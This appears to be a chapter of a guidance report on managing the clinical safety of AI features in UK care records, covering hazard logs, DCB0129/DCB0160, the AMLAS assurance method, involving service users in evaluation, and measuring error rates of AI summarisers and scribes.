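ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, lists three kinds of control in order of preference. The manufacturer should first make the design itself safer. If that is not enough, it should add protective measures, such as an alarm or an automatic stop. Information for safety, such as warnings and instructions, comes last, along with training where appropriate. A safer design works on every shift without relying on someone to read a warning, remember it and have time to act.

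Following ISO 14971 does not excuse a manufacturer from DCB0129. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that ISO 14971 also covers risks to users and the environment, while DCB0129 deals only with clinical risk to patients and requires a clinical safety officer.

In the invented row, copying the swallowing instruction without passing it through the model is a safer design, and withholding a doubtful summary is a protective measure. Human review usually belongs in the last group, because "check the summary against the notes" is an instruction, and its effect depends on the person who receives it. The software could support the check by refusing to release a summary until the senior care worker has opened the notes. That lock is a protective measure, but it doesn't guarantee that she compares the summary with the notes after opening them.

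Human review is still useful. A care worker who knows the resident may notice an error that no designer foresaw, which a rule about words related to swallowing can't do. But a manufacturer should not use review to avoid a design change that would remove an error, or lower a rating because of a check it has never tested.

Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust (TEWV) wrote its *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) to comply with DCB0160. The procedure separates evidence that a control exists from evidence that it works, two things that are easy to confuse. Before a system goes live, the trust traces each control to evidence that it is in place, such as a configuration decision, a test script, training material or an operating policy. It also works with users to evaluate whether controls are effective, through testing and monitoring after launch.

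For a senior care worker's check, the first kind of evidence could be a one-page policy requiring her to do it, which doesn't show what share of errors she catches. If the home measures that only through monitoring after launch, it has to set the residual rating before it knows the result. The cautious approach is to give the check no credit until the results arrive, as the invented log does.

### What the deploying organisation does again

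The deploying organisation has to repeat much of this work under DCB0160, because the manufacturer can't foresee every local arrangement. One home that buys the invented record may keep its diet sheets on paper in the kitchen. Another may have two residents called Margaret Evans, or a top floor where the tablets lose their connection and show yesterday's summary.

TEWV starts with the supplier's DCB0129 documents and its own plans for using the product. Its staff hold a hazard workshop, rate the risks, choose local controls and test them. The trust's clinical safety officer then writes a safety case that identifies the product as the trust has configured it, explains how staff confirmed that the key controls were in place, and gives the residual risk. Two internal groups consider it before launch. If a residual risk is too high and the clinical benefit does not justify it, the officer recommends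 against deploying the product without further controls.

Any health organisation that plans to use a product can ask for the manufacturer's safety documents and should receive them, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of purchasing requirements, requires these documents to be fit for the deploying organisation's purposes. NHS guidance for adopters tells them not to adopt technology that fails to meet the standards.

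For the invented record, the manufacturer would need to give each home its hazard log and safety case report, a list of the controls it expects the home to operate, the limits on safe use, and notice of changes. Organisations that use a product must also send safety information back to its manufacturer. When an incident suggests a fault in the product, TEWV reports it to the supplier with the trust's own view of the risk, and may ask for help from the supplier's clinical safety officer.

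The list of controls the home must operate is probably the most important item, and the easiest to overlook. Suppose the manufacturer's log relies on a senior care worker to check every summary, but the home's manager never sees that entry, assumes the manufacturer has made the summaries safe, and has no senior care worker on duty at night. Each safety case then depends on a control that the other party is not providing.

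TEWV has clinical safety officers, a change advisory group and an incident system to support this work. A care home with 40 residents may have only a manager and a deputy. DCB0160 covers adult social care, but the five care settings listed in its directory entry, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), are all health services. A small home could reasonably ask the manufacturer for a draft local hazard log, but it would still have to check the draft against its own kitchen, rota and residents.

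### When the software is a learned model

*Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare* (2022) points out that regulators designed their frameworks for largely rule-based software, whereas machine-learning software gets its behaviour from data. This difference affects the hazard log in at least three ways.

With a language model, the manufacturer can no longer list every failure. If ordinary software loses a swallowing instruction, an engineer can usually trace the loss to a faulty line of code, correct it and show that the fault has gone. A language model has no line of code for swallowing instructions. It may handle "thickened fluids only" correctly but drop "careful with her tea, you know what she's like", and nobody can write down every phrase it will mishandle. A more realistic log lists types of failure, such as omission, invention and confusion between residents,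 with a measured rate for each. The manufacturer then chooses controls that work whatever the cause, which is one reason to copy the swallowing instruction without passing it through the model.

A language model may also write two different summaries of the same notes, and one may omit what the other includes, so a single successful test proves little. To support a likelihood rating, the manufacturer needs to measure the error rate across many notes and repeated runs, using the same version and settings that the homes will use.

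The model may also change without any action by the manufacturer or the home, because many companies build products on a model that another company trains and hosts. TEWV's rules on third-party components fit this situation well, although the trust did not write them for AI. The trust warns that the original supplier has probably not assessed its component for use in healthcare, and that updates can introduce risks. It tells staff to confirm that the manufacturer's safety documents cover the component, and to look for a contractual duty to report changes in risk.

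If the model's owner replaced it, the worked example's figure of 60 unsuitable servings a year would apply only to the old model. The manufacturer can protect itself by contracting for a fixed version and repeating its tests before switching to a new one. Without such a contract, it may not know that the model has changed and needs testing again.

### Arguing that a learned component is safe: AMLAS

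The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, each with activities, documents and a reusable argument pattern. The patterns are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which links claims to the evidence for them and marks assumptions.

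The method starts from the hazards of the whole system. Safety engineers decide what the component must do to control those hazards. The top claim of the argument is that the component does this in a defined environment. The argument then splits into two branches, one on how the developers built the component and one on how it performs after installation. The table applies the six stages to the invented summary.

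| Stage | Claim about the invented summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The model meets the safety requirements that engineers have assigned to it, for shift handover in care homes | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the product, the homes and the people who check output |
| 2. Safety requirements | If at most one summary in 1,000 omits a swallowing instruction, the model's part of the risk is under control | Expert review or simulation |
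| 3. Data | The data represent the notes that care homes write | Data requirements with a justification; a log of how the team obtained the data; validation results |
| 4. Learning | The team chose and trained the model in a way that suits the requirements | Development records; internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on separate verification data | Verification results |
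| 6. Deployment | The model still meets the requirements inside the care record | Integration tests in realistic scenarios |

The difficult part is turning a safety concern into something a developer can measure. Hawkins and colleagues point out that developers can't measure a model's safety directly, only features such as error rates, and that some errors matter more than others. For example, a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than one that reads it as 70 mph. The invented summary could include 98 per cent of the facts in the notes and still be dangerous if the missing 2 per cent contained the swallowing instructions. Its requirements must therefore specify which omissions can hurt someone. They also have to cover robustness, which here means performing well on misspellings, abbreviations and the habits of different homes.

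AMLAS requires developers to consider whether data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To illustrate balance, the guidance cites DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data came 93.6 per cent from men, although hospitals would use the model for women too. On accuracy, it cites a study of eye disease in which one model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled the correct answers by discussion instead of by majority vote. Correct answers are also hard to settle for care notes, because two nurses may disagree about whether a summary must include "coughing a bit at lunch".

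Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to take account of human oversight, and of automation bias, when they decide what to require of the model. If engineers overestimate how many errors reviewers catch, they will set too weak a requirement for the model. Suppose the invented manufacturer will tolerate 20 unsuitable servings a year and assumes that reviewers catch 75 per cent of the errors. It can then accept a model that would cause 80 a year without review. If the reviewers actually catch 25 per cent, residents receive 60 unsuitable servings a year, three times the limit.

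AMLAS has limits for current products because it mainly addresses models that developers train once on labelled examples, particularly to sort cases into classes. The falls flag in the invented record might well be such a model. The summary is a worse fit, because a manufacturer that buys a general language model usually can't describe or inspect its training data. The manufacturer would have little evidence for stages 3 and 4, and would have to rely more on verification, integration tests and controls outside the model.

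The method also assumes that engineers have assigned the right requirements to the component, and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system. A perfect AMLAS argument about the summary would not reveal that the kitchen uses an old paper diet sheet.

NHS Digital's supplement fills some gaps for healthcare. It adds a safety requirement for drift, which happens when live data differ from the training data. NHS Digital also asks manufacturers to consider bias explicitly, and wants the manufacturer and the deploying organisation to agree who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it. If a manufacturer claims it can integrate and monitor a model without the deploying organisation's help, NHS Digital advises seeking clear evidence.

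### Objections to safety cases

The most serious objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, because a team that sets out to argue that its product is safe will tend to notice the evidence that supports its argument. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and argues that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. An earlier disaster gives the objection some support. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record was safe anyway.

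A supplier whose summariser has run for a year without a complaint has only weak evidence that it omits nothing, because an omission leaves no trace in the summary.

Another objection is that safety cases produce paperwork that nobody examines. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to one component of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and notes that the method yields 34 pieces of evidence. A small software company could fill in that many templates with plausible general statements instead of analysis.

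Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument at least exposes its assumptions. The claim that "one unsuitable serving in 1,000 is fatal" gives a critic a specific figure to dispute, unlike the claim that the product is safe because a human is in the loop. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", shorten them, concentrate them on the main hazards and make them understandable to operators. For the invented record, that would mean more effort on choking than on a misspelt name.

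These replies are convincing only if somebody outside the project reads the argument and looks for flaws in it. DCB0129 and DCB0160 put a clinical safety officer in charge, but the officer works for, or on behalf of, the organisation that wants to sell or use the product. At TEWV, the officer writes the safety case, internal groups approve it, and the procedure allows top management to request an independent audit.

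A modest remedy would be to give a nurse and a care worker from another care home a day with the invented summariser and ask them to write realistic notes that make it drop a swallowing instruction. The manufacturer would record every attempt in the safety case, including the failed ones. If the two succeeded several times in one morning, the manufacturer would have to reconsider its claim of one omission in 1,000.

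## Involving service users and frontline staff in evaluation

When a nurse and a care worker try to make the fictional summariser leave out a swallowing instruction, they are testing for a hazard already in the log. Service users, unpaid carers and staff can also identify harms that nobody has listed. Involving them makes a product safer only if the manufacturer asks the right people while it can still change the design, and then changes it.

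### What each group can see

A resident who refused a shower knows why, and her son knows what is normal for her. But neither sees other residents' records, so they can't tell whether an odd summary is a one-off.

Frontline staff know how people write and read the notes. A night worker may enter the same sentence for six residents, and a colleague may read only the top line of each summary. In *A Three-Way Partnership* (Greig, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reflects on a co-produced study of older people's moves between care settings, a practitioner describes this as knowledge of the "reality on the ground". But staff are less likely to notice loaded wording they use themselves.

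The manufacturer can search the summaries from all 100 homes for a phrase and compare versions of the model, but its engineers can't discover that the shower was cold if nobody wrote it down.

Service users should help judge the accuracy of care records as well as their tone, because the person a record describes may be the best judge of whether it is true. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), physicians scored answers to medical questions for accuracy, style and precision, while patients scored them for trust, comprehension and emotional tone. That division may suit general medical information, but it would leave service users out of checking whether their own records are accurate. Andrew Morley of the Social Care Institute for Excellence reports in *Designing for Dignity* that transcription tools have sometimes inferred independence where none existed, or softened a person's words until they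 no longer sounded like their own. His evidence is workshop feedback, so it doesn't show how often these errors occur, but a manager who wasn't in the room would find either one hard to spot.

### Consultation, involvement and co-production

The three terms differ mainly in who makes the decision.

| Level | Who decides | Example with the invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The manufacturer asks for views, then decides alone | Residents fill in a form about three screen layouts |
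| Involvement | Service users and staff work on the problem with the manufacturer, which keeps the final say | A group reviews summaries every month and proposes changes |
| Co-production | Service users, staff and the manufacturer share the decision | The group agrees which wording is unacceptable and how much of it would block a release |

People also use "involvement" as a general name for all three, which makes involvement easy to claim. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which regulates health and social care research in England, defines public involvement as research carried out "with" or "by" members of the public, according to *A novel framework for operationalising patient and public involvement*.

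*Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports a trial of ways to talk to surgical patients about AI. Three advisers with lived experience reviewed the patient materials and helped to remove technical and promotional wording, and a public group later commented on the findings. The paper describes this involvement as consultative because the contributors had no authority over the trial's design, outcomes or analysis.

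Consultation is enough for minor design choices such as font size, but the people who would suffer from a product's errors have a strong claim to share in deciding which errors would make it unacceptable. A co-production group can't take over the clinical safety officer's duty to approve the safety work under DCB0129, but it could hold its own veto, so that a release would need the agreement of both.

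### Whom to recruit

Organisers can most easily recruit people they already know, and these people tend to resemble one another. All four public members of Greig and colleagues' project were white women. The Kent Research Partnership, which helps care staff to do and use research, recruited its group of 12 people with lived experience of social care through existing contacts, a local People's Panel and online events. In *Involving Experts by Experience in Adult Social Care Research Capacity Building*, Mikelyte, Bates and colleagues report that members wanted younger people to join, but the leaders had limited success in finding them.

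A manufacturer can instead start from the hazard log and ask who would suffer each harm. For the invented record, those people include residents who have trouble swallowing, have Parkinson's disease or speak little English. They also include night workers and agency workers, whom organisers easily overlook in favour of enthusiastic staff who volunteered for the pilot.

Many residents have dementia, and a panel without them would leave out the people least able to correct a summary. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity relates to a particular decision at a particular time. A woman who can't manage her money may still be able to decide whether to spend ten minutes looking at a summary with someone she trusts. If she can't make that decision, the evaluator can learn from relatives, or watch how staff use the summary while caring for her, and should stop if she shows distress. If the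 evaluation counts as research, the law also requires a research ethics committee to approve her inclusion and the researchers to consult someone who can speak to her wishes. The HRA (2026) has called for greater clarity about when AI-related activities count as research, so a manufacturer should settle whether its evaluation does before it recruits anyone.

Some people need a different format. A man who doesn't speak might choose between picture cards while a care worker who knows his signs interprets. The evaluator should record the care worker's interpretation as part of the evidence.

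People who refuse the technology also belong in the evaluation, although they may not want to join a panel. When a relative objects to AI summaries, evaluators can learn whether the home has a workable alternative for that resident or whether her handover gets worse. Refusal may also stem from past experiences of care. In *Collaboration and co-design between research experts and experts with lived experience*, which concerns a project on predicting relapse in psychosis, Just, Van der Eycken and colleagues (2026) note that stigma and poor care can put people off treatment, particularly when users have had no meaningful part in developing it.

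### Payment and support

The Kent group had trouble with payment from the start because the institution that held the budget found its own processes too complicated. Another partner took over, using a short claim form and paying people within four to six weeks. Payment can also reduce a person's entitlement to some benefits. The organisers told people this before they joined, and referred them to specialists instead of giving advice themselves.

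Members received a £5 allowance for working from home, and the project provided web cameras and six technical drop-in sessions. Even so, members in the second survey mentioned Wi-Fi and other digital access problems more than any other barrier. A care home with weak Wi-Fi on the top floor is likely to have similar problems.

To take part in evaluation, staff need time more than equipment. Two of the four practitioners and managers in Greig and colleagues' project left before the end, one for family reasons and one because of a job change, although a successor replaced the second. A manufacturer that wants a night worker's opinion should pay the care home to cover her shift, or it will mostly hear from managers.

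People paid by a manufacturer may also soften their criticism for fear of losing the work. It helps to pay them for attending, whatever they say, and to let them publish their disagreements.

### When to involve them

Manufacturers and researchers mostly involve people at the start. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* (Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of digital tools for cancer care. Thirty-two involved people in design and early development, ten in implementation, and none in governance or monitoring after launch. Only two studies explicitly used AI or similar data-driven methods, so the review is stronger evidence about health apps in general than about AI.

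Involving people early is useful because they can still object to the whole idea of a tool. *Technology matters* describes an AI, not yet put into any service, that would analyse parents' speech to help assess children's mental health. The researchers asked a science fiction writer for two stories about its possible futures, then discussed them with young people and parents.

But a group can also start too early. The member of the public who co-leads the Kent group thinks it could have begun up to six months later, when there would have been tasks to keep people motivated. For the invented record, the manufacturer could involve people when it lists hazards, when it decides what a correct summary contains, when it has real output to show, and before each major release. Dantas and colleagues accept that model development and validation need technical expertise. But residents can say which omissions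 would matter to them without understanding how a model is trained.

### Workshops and public deliberation

Workshops are good at revealing what people value and what they would not accept. In March 2025 the Oxford Project on the responsible use of Generative AI in Social Care brought together 150 people, including care workers, people who draw on care, policymakers and technologists. They agreed that responsible use must support values such as human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity and wellbeing. They also issued six calls to action, including calls for regulation and for service users, carers and care workers to be involved in decisions. The organisers then published guidance that they describe as co-produced. A manufacturer could turn the agreed values into prompts for a hazard workshop, such as "how could this summary take away a resident's control?"

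IMPACT's seven local networks on AI in social care met at least four times each, so members had longer to learn and argue. They called for co-production of tools and guidelines "rather than mere consultation". Their plans were mostly for videos, guides and a survey of residents in Portsmouth, and none would test a particular product's output. One network, run by a Scottish care provider, proposed that staff should see themselves as editors and curators of AI text.

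The largest exercise was for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. As part of it, Ipsos ran deliberative workshops for the Health Foundation, a charity, with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that accuracy was their highest priority. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time, which is a more demanding standard than matching a clinician in a hurry. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that support depended on strong safeguards, with accuracy and human oversight essential.

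National Voices, a coalition of health and care charities, held three online workshops for the same Commission with 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability, groups that standard exercises may underrepresent. Participants discussed an AI scribe, a triage and booking system, and a diagnostic tool. Its report, *Good regulation for AI in healthcare*, records broad support for AI on condition that it has safeguards and human oversight, and does not replace professional judgement. Participants with a learning disability wanted a much stricter limit on acceptable error, and ruled out some high-stakes uses. The questions weren't identical to those Ipsos asked, but the contrast suggests that a standard that satisfies a cross-section of the public may not satisfy people with more to lose from a mistake.

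All of this can guide a regulator or inform a manufacturer's safety requirements. A care home can't use it to judge whether the invented summariser describes its residents fairly, because none of the participants looked at the summariser's output. The same limit applies to focus groups about a type of product, such as those on AI-assisted triage in Smith, Hamer-Hunt and colleagues' *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* (2026).

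### Scenarios, ratings, attacks and standing panels

In a scenario walk-through, people use the product on a realistic case. *PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that helps peer providers, who are support workers with their own experience of mental illness or addiction. Nine peer providers and six service users tried both the assistant and an ordinary language model on scenarios, in random order. One scenario was about a 19-year-old construction worker with no identity document and only temporary housing. All nine peer providers were willing to use the assistant. Four thought it gave better resources than the ordinary model, and one thought the reverse.

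The researchers also asked two experts to rate the resources that each system suggested. In a health scenario, the assistant scored 4.5 out of 5 and the ordinary model 4.1. In a housing scenario, the assistant scored only 3.7 against the ordinary model's 4.4, because its database held fewer housing services. The nine participants' enthusiasm would not have shown that the assistant was worse than the ordinary model for a person about to lose a home. A manufacturer should therefore ask participants to judge specific outputs as well as whether they would use the product.

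Rating real outputs requires criteria, and service users can help to write them. *Trauma-Informed AI Care Evaluation*, a draft scoring scheme for social care that has no results yet, includes criteria for avoiding stigmatising language and unwarranted inference. Raters will disagree, and an average score can hide this. If six people give a summary 1 out of 5 for dignity and six give it 5, the mean is 3, the same as if all twelve had given it 3. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed most about AI responses on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the disagreement came from different but coherent clinical outlooks. Some experts put safety first, some wanted to keep the person engaged, and others gave more weight to culture. A safety team would do better to read the lowest scores and ask the raters for their reasons than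 to rely on the average.

In adversarial testing, people try to make the product fail. Residents and relatives can contribute euphemisms, family jokes and local expressions that engineers might not think to type. Interviews suit products that people use alone, because nobody else sees the replies. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) asked people with mental health conditions how they felt before and after using a chatbot for support, and asked those who had been in therapy to compare therapy with the chatbot.

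A standing panel meets regularly, as the Kent group does every two months. Its members learn enough to challenge the developer and can notice when an old problem returns. But they also become less like ordinary users. After a year of meetings, a member may read a summary far more carefully than an ordinary resident would, so the manufacturer needs some newcomers each time.

### From a comment to safety evidence

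Pauline Vuyelwa Muswere-Enagbonma, a disabled leader who runs a home care company, warns in *Ethical AI Begins with Lived Experience* against labelling something "non-compliance" without examining the context. The invented care record could easily contain this mistake. The table uses invented results to follow one resident's comment through the manufacturer's safety process.

| Step | What happens |
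|---|---|
| Comment | Jean reads "non-compliant with personal care" in her summary. She says: "I said no because the water was cold." |
| Possible harm | She is upset. Care workers may offer her fewer washes, and her skin may become sore. A GP who reads the phrase may not ask whether washing hurts. |
| Hazard-log entry | The summary labels a resident's refusal of care and omits the reason. Causes: a three-line limit; staff who use the same phrase in their notes. |
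| Design change | The summary must state what the resident declined and any reason in the notes. |
| Retest | Testers run both versions on 400 sets of notes that record a refusal and a reason. The old version gives a label without the reason in 72 (18 per cent), and the new one in 8 (2 per cent). |
| Report back | The project lead shows Jean the new wording and tells her that some errors remain. |

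The retest should look for new harms as well as the old one. Suppose the new version leaves out the refusal altogether in 12 of the 400 summaries, compared with four before, and one of the 12 is a refusal of heart medicine. This is another hazard, possibly a worse one, which the manufacturer might address by copying refused doses directly from the medicines chart.

The score in the hazard log may stay the same. If the manufacturer rates Jean's distress as "minor" in severity and "very high" in likelihood, the score is 3 both before and after the change, because the label will still appear more than once a year across the 100 homes. The manufacturer should therefore record the fall from 18 to 2 per cent beside the score, and rate the risk of missed pain in a separate row.

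Reporting back is courteous, and it also tests the new wording. Jean might approve of it but add that she sometimes refuses because she doesn't want a man to wash her, and that she would rather not have every agency worker read why. No one had considered that a fuller summary could expose something private, so her comment goes back to the first step.

Comments can get lost at several points, such as when a note-taker writes "user dislikes tone" and leaves out the cold water. It is safer to log the person's own words, with the date and product version, and to have the clinical safety officer hear them directly. Some comments also need action outside the project. The home's manager should hear about the shower that day, and a remark that suggests abuse has to go through the home's safeguarding procedure. If the manufacturer decides against a change, it should tell Jean why.

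### The arithmetic of small panels

Suppose a problem affects 5 per cent of residents, and everyone affected would notice it. The chance that none of 12 randomly chosen residents has the problem is 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 0.54. A panel of 12 therefore has a 46 per cent chance of including at least one affected resident. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take a panel of 59.

| Share of residents affected | Chance that a panel of 12 includes one | Panel needed for a 95 per cent chance |
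|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 93 per cent | 14 |
| 10 per cent | 72 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 46 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 11 per cent | 299 |

These figures are optimistic. If only half of those affected notice the problem, the chance of finding one that affects 5 per cent of people falls from 46 to 26 per cent, and the manufacturer needs 119 people. Staff also don't count towards the total when only residents experience the problem. For a problem that affects 5 per cent of residents, a panel of six residents and six care workers has a 26 per cent chance of including someone affected. The six service users in Mo and colleagues' study gave the same chance for any problem that common. Twelve residents from one home are also less informative than 12 from different homes, because the same staff write all their notes.

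A small panel's failure to report a problem is weak evidence of safety. If a problem affected 22 per cent of residents, a random panel of 12 would include no one affected about one time in 20.

Choosing participants deliberately can help more than recruiting a larger number. Suppose the summariser garbles the wishes of half the residents who speak little English, and they make up a tenth of all residents. The problem again affects 5 per cent of residents overall, but if the manufacturer recruits four who speak little English, it has a 94 per cent chance of including someone affected. This works only for groups that somebody has thought of, which is a reason to keep a few places open to anyone.

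A panel is also unsuited to measuring how often an error occurs, which takes a much larger test of outputs. But it can find a kind of harm that nobody had listed, and one person is enough for that. Without Jean's comment, the testers would have had no reason to do the count that produced the figure of 18 per cent.

### Measuring the effect of involvement

Mikelyte and colleagues used three methods to assess the Kent group, and argue that one alone is unlikely to be enough. The first is an impact log, which lists what members said at each meeting and what changed as a result. For instance, it recorded how members shaped the priority-setting events and the role of the project's researchers. The log doesn't show how members felt, so the group also designed an anonymous survey to repeat every six months. Six people completed each of the first two rounds. In the first, two wrongly thought they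 were on a steering or oversight group. By the second, respondents largely agreed about the group's purpose.

The third method, the CUBE framework, concerns power. Members use sliding scales to rate whether there are different ways to contribute, how strong their voice is, whether they can influence the agenda, and how much changes because of them. Over half of the nine members who took part felt they had a strong voice, but judging by the ratings, staff mostly set the agenda. One person said an item would go on the agenda if she gave a good reason for it. The co-lead then began to invite agenda items more actively, and two members took over the impact log. Their taking over made the log harder to compare over time, but the team thought the change was worthwhile.

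Two reporting frameworks can make claims about involvement easier to check. GRIPP2 is a checklist for reporting public involvement in research, and the surgical communication trial used it to describe when people contributed and what difference they made. ACTIVE, which *Public Involvement in a Systematic Review Project* applies, covers who took part, how the researchers recruited them, at what stage they contributed, and how much control they had. Researchers can report fully under either framework even when involvement changed very little.

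None of these methods measures whether a product became safer. The invented manufacturer could get closer by tracking what each comment led to. Suppose a panel made 40 comments in six months, of which 11 led to new entries in the hazard log and six to design changes, and four of those changes passed a retest. A buyer would learn much more from those numbers than from the number of workshops, provided the buyer could also read the entries, because a manufacturer could otherwise improve its figures by logging trivial complaints.

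### The charge of tokenism, and the replies

Critics say involvement is often tokenistic, meaning that the organisation collects a few opinions, carries on as planned and advertises the result. Dantas and colleagues warn of "symbolic participation" because few of the studies they reviewed involved people after the design stage or measured outcomes such as trust and fairness. A panel that first sees a product a month before launch can change the wording of a label but probably not the decision to summarise refusals at all. National Voices wants patients to have a say at every stage, including purchasing and the monitoring of products in use.

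Generative AI allows an easier form of tokenism, in which a developer asks a chatbot to play a service user. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* argues that a chatbot could not replace people with lived experience, however accurate it became. A simulated resident couldn't report that the water was cold, though it might well object to "non-compliant", since plenty of published writing criticises the term.

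Muswere-Enagbonma answers the charge that co-production is marketing by calling her company's co-production "design discipline, not branding". Her team asks who is most likely to be harmed if a design is wrong, which is a good question for any hazard workshop. The company has its own software platform, but her article gives no example of a feature that changed because of the answer. Without one, her statement does not distinguish the company from a supplier that involves people only for publicity.

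Other practitioners answer that sharing power takes time, and that partial influence is still worth having. Greig and colleagues describe co-production as an evolving process in which roles differ but everyone deserves equal respect. In Kent, staff still largely controlled the agenda nearly two years after the group first met, and this began to change only after members raised it in the evaluation. The advisers to the surgical trial had no vote, but their involvement led to clearer materials for patients.

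These are fair replies to the claim that anything short of co-production is worthless. But a manufacturer still shouldn't call consultation co-production or cite a panel as proof of safety. A care home can ask for the hazard-log entries that began with a service user's comment, the retest results, and one example of a feature that the manufacturer delayed or dropped because the panel objected. A manufacturer that has involved people seriously for a year should be able to find these easily.

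## Testing AI output for errors before live use

Jean's comment alerted the invented manufacturer to an error, but only a test on 400 sets of notes showed how often it occurred. Most testing before launch counts errors in this way. The manufacturer runs the AI feature on a set of inputs, compares the output with what it should have contained, and decides whether the errors are rare and mild enough for staff to start using the feature. The manufacturer can then run it on live records with the output hidden, and later let a few staff use it under supervision.

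### Building the test set

A test set pairs each input with a list of what a correct output must include. For the invented summary, an input is 24 hours of notes about one resident, and the list might include a fall at 4 a.m. and a new instruction to thicken drinks.

Real care notes make the best test inputs because their half-finished sentences, misspelt medicines and entries copied from the day before are hard to imitate. But confidentiality rules can limit the test. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used real records from a London council and could not move them to more powerful computers in the cloud. Partly for this reason, the study used no text longer than 500 words, although a full care record can span decades.

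A language model can write synthetic records, which avoid the confidentiality problem but may be unrealistic. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* examined seven models that generated health records for 20 diseases. For 14 of the diseases, the mix of men and women differed significantly from the real mix across all seven models. Rickman repeated the council study on about 400 synthetic notes and got similar results. Synthetic records can therefore be useful, but a manufacturer should compare them with real ones before relying on them.

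A random sample of notes shows how often errors occur in ordinary use, but it contains few of the rare cases that could kill someone. If a new swallowing instruction appears in one set of notes in 500, a random sample of 300 sets has a 55 per cent chance of containing none. The manufacturer therefore needs a second collection of notes, chosen because errors in them would be dangerous, including notes with allergies, changed doses, and instructions that a later entry reverses. It should report the results separately, because the error rate on deliberately difficult notes is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

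Allergies belong among the cases used to test AI output before live use, even if the overall error rate is low. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on simulated medication histories and found 46 errors in 2,160 items, or about 2 per cent. In one of these errors, the scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as no known allergies.

For an AI scribe, the test inputs also have to include the kinds of voices it will record, such as those of a man whose speech is slurred after a stroke, a care worker with a strong Glaswegian accent, or a daughter interpreting for her mother while the television is on. Some transcription errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the drug name pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. An error in a dose, however, would look normal. The invented summary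 works from text, so its test set needs notes by staff who write English as a second language and notes full of local expressions.

### Defining errors and grading them by harm

Testers need to agree on what an error is before they start counting. The table lists four types, with invented examples of each. An error of any type can be trivial or dangerous.

| Error | Trivial example | Dangerous example |
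|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out that a resident watched the snooker | Leaves out that her drinks need thickening |
| Fabrication | Says she enjoyed lunch, when nobody recorded it | Says she took her heart medicine, when nobody recorded it |
| Wrong attribution | Credits the day shift with a night worker's note | Gives one resident's diabetes to another with the same name |
| Distorted emphasis | Opens with a cancelled haircut | Puts new confusion last, after three lines about bingo |

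An error that changes only a few words can still cause harm. "Needs thickener" and "no longer needs thickener" share most of their words, but a care worker who confuses them could cause someone to choke. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) criticises common automated scores because they mainly measure how closely a text resembles one written by an expert. The study's raters instead called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

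*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) used a severity scale from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm), again assuming that nobody corrected the error. One note wrongly told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which scored 4. Another left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living, which scored 3. A score of 3 may be reasonable in a hospital clinic, but in a social worker's assessment that discussion could be the most important part of the visit. A care product therefore needs its own guide to severity. The simplest option is to add lost dignity, wrong eligibility decisions and missed safeguarding concerns to the scale that the manufacturer already uses in its hazard log.

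### Error rates in recent scribe studies

Taylor and colleagues studied a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They found omissions in 18 per cent of the rated notes, fabrications in 11.5 per cent, and wrongly included or misattributed information in 9.3 per cent. Nineteen notes, or 5.3 per cent, had an error that scored 4 or 5. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot and rated notes of their own appointments, usually on the same day. They knew what the patient had said, but they could have forgotten the same detail that the scribe left out.

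Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check every sentence of 450 AI notes against transcripts of mock GP consultations, with a senior clinician settling disagreements. The doctors found fabricated or unsupported content in 1.47 per cent of the notes' sentences, and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45 per cent of the transcripts' sentences. Fabrications were more often major (44 per cent, against 17 per cent of omissions), but omissions were much more common and accounted for 286 major errors, compared with 84 from fabrications. A manufacturer that tested only for fabrications would have missed most of these major errors.

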